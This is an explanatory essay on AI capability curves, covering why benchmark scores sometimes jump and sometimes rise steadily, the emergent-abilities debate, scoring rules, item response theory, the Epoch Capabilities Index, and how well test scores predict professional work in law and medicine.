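# Abrupt and Gradual Gains in AI Capability, and What Benchmark Curves Say About Professional Work

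## What a capability curve shows and what it leaves out

Researchers measure what an AI system can do mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Plotting the scores of successive systems gives a capability curve, and these curves are now the main evidence for claims about how fast AI is improving. On narrow sets of tasks, scores often stay low for a while and then rise steeply within months. In late July 2026, OpenAI said it was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published five weeks later by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a score of 62.7% for a newer OpenAI model. Scores that combine many kinds of task rise more steadily. The research organisation Epoch AI merges nearly 40 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, where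 the best available model's score has risen about 14 points a year, roughly in a straight line, since September 2024.

Abrupt and gradual gains in AI capability may be the same kind of progress, measured by tests that respond to it differently. Scores on tests of law and medicine have also been rising, and it matters in practice whether a higher score predicts how well the same system does the work of a lawyer or a doctor.

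Workers have the most direct stake in the answers. If models go from useless to reliable on a group of tasks within a year, the people who do those tasks get little warning. Small yearly improvements on every task would give people time to adjust, but leave them few kinds of text-based work to move into. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) makes both arguments, and calls the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide. A medical board or bar association that decides what a licensed professional may delegate to software needs to know how often the software fails on real cases, which an exam score may not show. Some companies and governments require stricter safety controls once a model's test score passes a set threshold. Such a rule works only if the score rises slowly enough for someone to notice that it is nearing the threshold, and if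 passing the threshold indicates something about the model outside the test.

### Benchmarks and the curves drawn from them

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some broader ability. In GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is of interest mainly because it is supposed to indicate the broader ability, but the link between the two is often weak. For the same study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% took material from human exams and other existing sources.

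A task family is a set of tasks that require much the same skill, such as one type of puzzle or one type of contract review. Some benchmarks consist of a single family and others mix dozens, and readers cannot tell which from the final score.

A capability curve plots the scores of a series of models on the same tasks against something that puts the models in order. Each score depends partly on the model's harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so comparing models run in different harnesses is partly a comparison of the harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history of play. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

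The other weakness of a capability curve is statistical error. In Epoch AI's table, o3, dated April 16, 2025, scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated March 31. A gain of that size in 16 days would be a pace of about 55 points a year, but the 90% intervals around the two scores overlap, so the difference may be mostly noise.

A curve on fixed tasks is also useful for only a short time. For years researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to identify. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*), so the test no longer distinguishes good methods from better ones. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years.

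### What goes on the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis of a capability curve usually shows a model's release date, its size (the number of adjustable parameters) or its training compute (the total amount of calculation used to train it). The choice of axis can make a jump appear or disappear.

Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by ten points for every tenfold increase in compute. A company releases four models, six months apart. The second uses twice the compute of the first, the third uses twice that of the second, and the fourth uses a hundred times that of the third. If the first model scores 20%, the others score 23%, 26% and 46%. Plotted against release date, scores rise slowly for a year and then jump. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, the four points lie on a straight line. The jump came from a large increase in compute, while the relation between compute and score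 stayed the same. Someone affected by the fourth model may reasonably reply that the date matters more, because that is when the model arrived.

Developers of the leading models publish little about them, so analysts often have little choice about what to plot scores against. Epoch AI staff note that compute figures for closed models are limited, especially for recent ones. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, had to use release date in place of scale when analysing a leaderboard of current models, because most parameter counts were missing. Date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor that the benchmarks shared, and compute added little once Zhu had removed the effect of date. But later models usually have newer data, better algorithms and more refinement after the main training run, as well as more compute, and a curve by date cannot separate the effects of these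 changes. The changes may not all have the same effect, since Mertens and colleagues found that larger models and newer models differ from their predecessors in different ways. Scores can also be plotted against cost, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* uses the price of attempting each task.

Even when the underlying improvement is steady, the curve for a single benchmark is rarely a straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model it as an S-shape:

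score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. α sets how steep the S-curve is and reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, α is large, and a model that can do one needs only a little more capability to do most of them.

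Ho and colleagues estimate that C for the leading models has risen by about 0.55 units a year. To go from 10% to 90% on a test, a model needs to gain 4.4/α units, which takes eight years if α is 1 and one year if α is 8. The same steady rise in capability could therefore look slow on one test and sudden on another. This calculation assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this isn't true, but they adopt the assumption because it is simple and fits the scores fairly well.

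### Abrupt and gradual

A crashing wave and a rising tide differ in two measurable properties. The first is transition time, which is how long successive models take to go from mostly failing a task to mostly solving it. The cut-offs are a matter of choice, but for illustration, mostly failing could mean succeeding on at most 20% of attempts, and mostly solving could mean succeeding on at least 80%. The second is breadth, the share of tasks that improve together. A crashing wave has a short transition time and little breadth, while a rising tide has a long transition time and a lot of breadth. The two properties are worth measuring separately because other combinations are possible. Models could master almost everything within a few months, or improve slowly for years on a single skill.

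A benchmark average doesn't show either property. The table below gives invented success rates for four models, released six months apart, on ten tasks grouped into five families of two. A success rate is the share of attempts that meet the standard.

| Tasks | Case A: release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Case B: release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
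| 1–2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 3–4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 5–6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 7–8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The bottom row gives the same straight line in both cases. In Case A, each family of tasks goes from failure to a perfect score in a single six-month step, and a fifth of the tasks improve at a time. In Case B, every task improves at every step and takes eighteen months to go from 20% to 80%.

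If a firm buys the fourth model to do task 9, the model always fails in Case A and succeeds four times in five in Case B. In Case A, a firm can learn which tasks the model fails and trust it with the rest. In Case B, any answer may be wrong, so someone has to check them all.

Telling the two cases apart requires results for each task, preferably over repeated attempts, rather than just a headline score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) comes with a public dataset of results on individual items, covering 56 benchmarks and 53 models.

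### From test scores to professional work

Professional competence is reliable performance on the work itself, which includes finding the facts, judging which of them matter, and answering for errors. A test usually supplies the facts, makes it simpler to judge which matter, and leaves out accountability for errors. An exam question about a contract dispute sets out the relevant facts in a paragraph, whereas a practicing lawyer may have to find them in several hundred emails, with some missing, from a client who may be mistaken about what the dispute is. The lawyer also has to answer for bad advice. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to its own test, treating scores as evidence of observed performance rather than underlying competence.

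A test can predict how well someone will do a job even if it is very different from the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but whose block test may predict something the employer does care about. To find out, the employer gives the test, later obtains an independent measure of the performance of interest (the criterion), and computes the correlation between the two. The test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast that later performance, and it has to be measured rather than judged by how closely the test resembles the job.

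Psychologists use a broader term, construct validity, for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. AI benchmarks have had little scrutiny of either sort. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated. Asking whether a benchmark "predicts" real work is also ambiguous, because a benchmark could forecast at least three things, and forecasting one well does not guarantee forecasting another.

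Buyers mostly want to know which of two models is better. According to Zhu, leaderboard rankings now inform what organisations purchase and what regulators scrutinise. But the ranking can depend on the test. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with results from LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A model that does better on one does not necessarily do better on the other.

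Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on four popular common-sense benchmarks predict performance on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. They ran 23 openly available models from six families on both sets of tests, then fitted a statistical model on five families and used it to predict results for the sixth. The benchmark scores consistently improved on predictions from model size and general test performance for only a few of the eight tasks, including the one on false beliefs. Sarcasm remained hard to predict, and cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks did no better. The study offers only limited evidence about professional work, since the eight tasks were also small test sets and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. But it suggests that a benchmark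 named after a skill can be an unreliable guide to which model has more of that skill.

A regulator is more likely to need to know how often a model will get real work right, which can't be inferred from how it ranks against other models. If two models score 90% and 80% on an exam but handle 50% and 40% of actual files correctly, the exam ranks them correctly but overstates both success rates by forty percentage points. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the error rate on a test estimates the error rate to expect on future cases if the test items are independent of the model (which rules out training on them), are drawn at random from the same population as those cases, and are numerous enough. Client files and patients are not drawn from the same population as exam questions, so using an exam score to support a claim about legal or medical work requires a further argument with its own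 evidence.

Predicting when models will reach a given standard takes a trend as well as a score. Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model succeeds at it half the time. They got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide even though the forecast only goes from one set of test results to another and doesn't cover workplace performance. Forecasting a date for professional work would also require linking test scores to success rates on the job, and an error in that link could shift the date by years. If a test score climbs ten points a year and success on the job runs twenty points behind it, a forecaster who reads the date off the test will be two years early.

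## How the scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

A capability curve depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. If an answer earns a point only when every part is right, a model can improve steadily with almost no change in its score, then gain most of the points within a short time. This effect may explain some of the best-known jumps in language models' abilities, but researchers still disagree about how much of the evidence it explains.

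### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Plotted against model size or training compute, scores stay close to the level of random guessing, then rise well above it once models pass a certain scale. Extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the rise.

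One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stay close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rise sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models do the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects including law and history, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing on average, while some with 70 to 280 billion do much better.

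Flat scores can mislead developers. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced it, also proposed two statistics for describing how scores change with size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the scores of successively larger models, then:

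linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. One big jump greatly increases the mean of the squared steps, which lowers linearity, but it barely affects the median, so breakthroughness stays high. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their breakthroughness is 8.5 and their linearity is about 2.1. Three equal steps from 5% to 90% would give 3 on both measures, which is the highest linearity possible for four models.

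Breakthroughness is very sensitive to how flat the rest of the curve is. Scores of 1%, 2%, 3% and 90% have a breakthroughness of 89, ten times that of Berti and colleagues' example, although the final jump is only 17 points larger.

According to Berti and colleagues, tasks with high breakthroughness include detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic. For tasks that improve smoothly, the available evidence is a classification that Wei and colleagues made by hand, without the two formulas. It includes general knowledge, unit conversion, understanding dates and simple arithmetic. Tasks labelled as analogical reasoning or word-sense disambiguation were among the most likely to be emergent, but Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend overall. They put the chemical elements task in the smooth group, so even experts' classifications depend on the method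 they use.

### Why all-or-nothing scoring produces jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Their argument starts with tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so lower is better. Average loss is known to fall smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law. For a model with N parameters, and with c and α as constants (α is negative), Schaeffer and colleagues write:

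loss = (N/c)^α

The probability q of getting a single token right is then exp(−loss), which also changes smoothly. But suppose a task needs L correct tokens and is scored by exact match, which gives one point for a perfect answer and nothing for any other. If errors are independent, the chance of a point is about q^L. If a researcher counts wrong tokens instead, the average count is about L(1 − q), which falls linearly as q rises.

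The same calculation applies to any task with a list of requirements. An all-pass score is the share of tasks on which a model meets every requirement. A partial-credit score is the share of all requirements that it meets, counted across tasks. If each task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, its partial-credit score is 90% but its all-pass score is only 12%, because 0.90^20 is about 0.12. The all-pass score rises to 36% when the partial-credit score reaches 95%, and to 82% when the partial-credit score reaches 99%.

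Most of the change in the all-pass score happens near the top of the partial-credit scale. The all-pass score rises from 20% to 80% as q rises from 92.3% to 98.9%, which takes a little over two years if q rises by three points a year. But those last points may be harder to gain than earlier ones, since the error rate has to fall to a seventh of its starting value.

If the power law holds all the way down to small models, however, a longer answer shifts the exact-match curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. With α at −1, for example, a model needs to be 20 times larger to score as well on 20 tokens as on one. The single-token score rises just as steeply, but at smaller sizes. Among the larger models it is already near its maximum and looks almost flat, while the exact-match score rises sharply.

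### When errors come together

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. The all-pass score depends heavily on how errors cluster. A model that misunderstands one assignment may fail most of its requirements but make no errors on other assignments. For the same partial-credit score, clustering usually gives a higher all-pass score.

The table shows tasks with 20 requirements under three assumptions. In the middle case, half the tasks are easy and have a tenth of the average error rate, while the other half have 1.9 times the average. At a partial-credit score of 90%, the two error rates are 1% and 19%.

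| Partial-credit score | All-pass score, independent errors | All-pass score, most errors in the harder half of tasks | All-pass score, failed tasks fail every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 42% | 90% |
| 95% | 36% | 52% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 83% | 99% |

The 70-point rise shrinks to 41 points in the middle case and to 9 in the last. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would spread them. If a model misses one of the 20 requirements on every task, it scores 95% under partial credit and zero under all-pass. A partial-credit score is compatible with almost any all-pass score, so the only reliable way to learn the all-pass score is to measure it.

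### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact match, accuracy jumped when the answer was four or five digits long. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and reported smooth improvement. They also gave the models more questions, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred-question test and appear to lack the ability. With enough questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

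Researchers showed that a metric alone can produce jumps by creating them in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. The networks compressed and reconstructed pictures, and their average error fell smoothly as they grew. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the smooth trend became abrupt.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had listed by hand for BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The second gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The 92% figure is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most BIG-bench tasks used one of them anyway. The explanation for long answers also doesn't carry over to multiple choice, where the model has only one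 choice to get right. A model can raise its probability for the correct option from 10% to 24% and earn nothing, then earn the full point when that option overtakes its nearest rival. That explains a jump on one question, but the score for a whole test jumps only if many questions reach this point at about the same model size.

Berti and colleagues think the case is weaker than it looks. In their example, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong, but the correct answer is 9724, so it is off by 7,000. Edit distance gives that answer most of the credit, so a smooth curve may show improvement in something other than arithmetic. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100, a threshold that even scores of 1%, 2%, 3% and 90% would not meet.

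Wei and colleagues had raised the possibility of a metric effect themselves, and rescored three tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct text. The jumps remained, but the rescoring doesn't settle whether the choice of metric produced them, because a metric can give partial credit and still respond unevenly to improvement. The metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare overlapping stretches of words. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

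### Thresholds that remain under continuous scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence that some thresholds are real. It plots scores against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the text used for its main training run. A small model trained for a long time therefore appears alongside a larger one trained more briefly if both predict text equally well.

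The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested versions saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text. The tests were 12 datasets, six in each language, covering factual questions, reading comprehension, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, school and professional exams, and mathematical word problems. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of size.

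On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near random guessing until loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K word problems. Du and colleagues suspect that these four datasets are harder than the rest.

Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation on MMLU and C-Eval by replacing accuracy with two continuous measures, which can register any small change in a model's probabilities. The threshold still appeared when they measured the probability given to the correct answer. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but no model beat 0.75, the score for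 giving each of four options a probability of 25%, until its loss fell below the threshold. The early improvement could come from models learning to make less confident guesses without getting better at identifying the right answer.

To support their case, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. Wei and colleagues had looked at LaMDA's probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, and the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together until a certain model size, where they separated and accuracy rose. A smooth curve on a continuous measure can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

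Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a jump, with scores climbing gradually as loss fell below 2.2. They used continuous measures only on the two exam sets, so the all-pass explanation could still account for the results on the word problems, where an answer takes several steps. A loss of 2.2 also can't serve as a general warning level, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

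### Luck in training

Developers usually train one model at each size, so a jump between two sizes may partly reflect luck in the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. With one model at each size, a developer could easily see three failures followed by two successes and conclude that the skill appears at the fourth size.

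Zhao and colleagues found this pattern by training small networks many times. For one task, they trained 200 copies at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of copies scoring above 20% rose gradually, except for a sudden change between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret that change as marking the minimum capacity needed for the task.

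They repeated the exercise on MMLU with a language model of half a billion parameters, resetting its final layers 80 times and continuing its training to produce 80 versions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training material, one group of versions scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The failing versions had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so much of the difference between the groups came from following the test's format rather than knowing the subjects.

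Both splits remained under continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. But these models were small or partly retrained. Training hundreds of copies of a leading model would be far too expensive, so it's unclear how much luck matters for the systems people use at work.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looks for the cause inside the models. It covers Pythia, an openly available family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. Abilities appeared sharply, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task relies on. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens a model uses to produce the next one. A model can learn such a pattern suddenly while its average loss continues to fall smoothly.

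Berti and colleagues conclude from the research so far that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others in place. Their evidence for real thresholds includes a study by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain proportion of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The threshold was still visible in the loss.

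A reanalysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets of openly available models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The large number of models makes this look like stronger evidence against jumps than it is. Models from different developers may acquire a skill at different sizes, and a curve fitted to all of them would smooth out the individual jumps, much as an average over many tasks does.

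Berti and colleagues would rather look for an internal mechanism than keep arguing about benchmark curves. They think the best evidence that an ability is emergent is a mechanism that explains it, preferably one researchers can alter to change the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei catalogued have not been tested this way.

### Jobs that accept only complete work

For someone deciding whether to use a model, the cause of a jump often matters less than whether the metric fits the job. A tax return with one wrong entry out of twenty is still wrong. Some tests built on legal assignments report all-pass scores for this reason. Wei and colleagues similarly consider exact match the only sensible metric for unscrambling words. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether people's judgments of quality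 have thresholds.

Suppose a firm gives a model 100 assignments, each with 20 independent requirements, and can use only those that meet all 20. When the model meets 90% of requirements, the firm gets about 12 usable assignments. When it meets 99%, the firm gets about 82. The model may have improved smoothly, but it has gone from nearly useless to useful, and a worker who used to do those assignments would feel the effect of the jump from 12 to 82.

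The partial-credit score matters more if someone corrects the work before it goes out. In the same example, the number of errors to fix falls from 200 to 20. Even at the lower level, fixing two errors per assignment might be quicker than starting from scratch, as long as the reviewer can find them without redoing the work. A firm with good reviewers could benefit well before the all-pass score rises.

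Partial-credit scores also help with forecasting. While almost every assignment still fails, a rise from 80% to 90% of requirements met is easy to detect, but if errors are independent, the all-pass score rises only from about 1% to 12%. A forecaster who tracks the partial-credit score has a better chance of anticipating the jump in the all-pass score, but also needs some all-pass results to see how the errors cluster.

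## Why averages over many tasks rise more steadily than single tasks

A single ability can appear suddenly because of the scoring rule, a real threshold or luck in training. An average over many abilities can still rise steadily if the jumps come at different times.

### Clustered and spread thresholds

Suppose every task has a threshold level of ability, and a model always fails below it and always succeeds at or above it. A model's average score is then the share of tasks whose thresholds it has reached, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. As ability grows, the average rises quickly where many thresholds lie close together and slowly where they are sparse.

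Suppose two hypothetical benchmarks have 100 tasks each. In the first, one task has its threshold at each level from 1 to 100. In the second, ten tasks have their thresholds at each level from 46 to 55. Every six months, a developer releases a model ten points more able than the last.

| Ability | Average score, spread thresholds | Average score, clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0% |
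| 30 | 30% | 0% |
| 40 | 40% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 60% | 100% |
| 70 | 70% | 100% |

The first benchmark shows steady progress, while the second stays at 0% for a year and then rises to 100% within the next. Yet on both benchmarks, each task goes from certain failure to certain success in a single release, and ability rises at the same pace throughout. A task with a threshold of 50 could appear on both, and the same model would be the first to solve it on each.

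So the shape of the curve depends partly on how much benchmark designers vary the difficulty of their questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off for a designer with 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but insensitive elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wide range of capability, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

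Averaging also smooths progress when tasks require unrelated skills and no single scale of ability exists. But the average will still jump if many task families improve abruptly at the same time, as they might when a new training method or a better harness helps with all of them.

The threshold model assumes that a more able model never does worse on a task, which isn't always true. Berti and colleagues describe how, across tasks of differing difficulty, performance falls and then rises on some as models grow, and rises and then falls on others. The average can look flat while results on individual tasks change a great deal.

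### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to training loss. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills and facts, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th most used quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

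The loss that a network could still remove depends on how often it needs the quanta it has not yet learned. After n quanta, under these assumptions:

remaining loss ∝ n^−α

The curve is nearly smooth when n is large, although each quantum on its own produces a jump. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss follows the same power law in model size.

To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contain an odd or even number of ones. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples and the hundredth makes up about one in 1,800. On each subtask, a network's loss stayed flat and then dropped. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, because going from guessing to near-perfect answers on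 the hundredth subtask hardly changes it.

The theory fits real language models less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about ten million tokens of text. Loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which the researchers interpret as a sign that predicting those tokens takes several quanta. But one would also expect gradual improvement if there were no quanta, so these results don't favour the theory over its rivals.

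Later work keeps the idea of discrete skills but disputes how networks acquire them. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model can accurately predict how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training steps. This model seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim it describes them fully. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

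Even if the theory is right, a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee a smooth benchmark curve. The loss weights each skill by how often the training text requires it, so the rare skills that networks learn late have little effect. Benchmark designers can give those skills much more weight through the questions they choose. If all the questions on a benchmark depended on a few rare skills of similar frequency, the thresholds for learning them would be close together and the score would jump.

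### Placing models and tasks on one scale

The thresholds in the example above are invented. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, offers a way to estimate them from results. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that these models relate a trait nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, to the answers people give, and place each person on a continuum of that trait. With AI models in place of people, a common version gives the probability that model m succeeds at task i as:

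P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)))

The model's ability θₘ, the task's difficulty bᵢ and the discrimination aᵢ play the same roles as C, D and α in the S-curve of Ho and colleagues, but for a single task. The log-odds of success, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, equals aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ), so it rises linearly with ability. A very large aᵢ gives the all-or-nothing threshold of the earlier example.

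The average still rises faster on the clustered benchmark than on the spread benchmark when single tasks improve gradually. Suppose aᵢ is 0.28 for every task, so that success on one task goes from 20% to 80% over ten points of ability, or six months. The average then takes about seven months to go from 20% to 80% on the clustered benchmark and three years on the spread benchmark.

The formula can also be used to compare two models that have never taken the same test, through a third model that has taken both tests. Suppose the third model scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If each test behaves like a single task with a discrimination of 1, the third model's ability is 1.4 units above the difficulty of the easy test and 1.4 below that of the hard test, so the hard test is 2.8 units harder. A model that scores 50% on the hard test is therefore 2.8 units more able than one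 that scores 50% on the easy test.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted models' scores on whole benchmarks from 5% of the questions, using complete results from 30 other models. Their predictions were close, which suggests that many questions on a benchmark carry overlapping information. The best method, a form of regression on well-chosen questions, usually beat methods based on item response theory. Bowyer and colleagues also give a version of the item response formula in which ability has several dimensions, so a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

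### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of formula but treats a whole benchmark as a single task, with its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI requires each model to have results on at least four benchmarks, and models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the rest.

The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths.

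The steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 reflects the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rise at 6 points a year for models that don't do this. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest at the time. By November 11, 2026, Astra's score was 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had overtaken it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.2's score as 174 in *The Epoch Brief*.

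A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have reached about 168 by then, so the new score is above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues point out that this score is a single data point.

Scores can change after a model's release because Epoch AI fits all of them together and refits them as results come in. They can also change when the method does. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced better-justified estimates of uncertainty, and the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The new version gives only a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

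The logistic curve also never reaches 100%, so an analyst has to trim a perfect score to something slightly lower. Trimming it to 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, and trimming it to 99.9% gives 6.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, finds that this choice affects the index. The choice is likely to matter more as models score 100% on more of the benchmarks.

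The index can hide jumps for two reasons. First, each benchmark is only a small part of the evidence about a model, so a leap on one moves the index only a little. Second, if scores on a benchmark leap from one model to the next, the fit can give that benchmark a steep slope, which means a small gain in capability is expected to produce a large gain in score. The index then keeps rising steadily, and the jump shows up only in the benchmark's slope.

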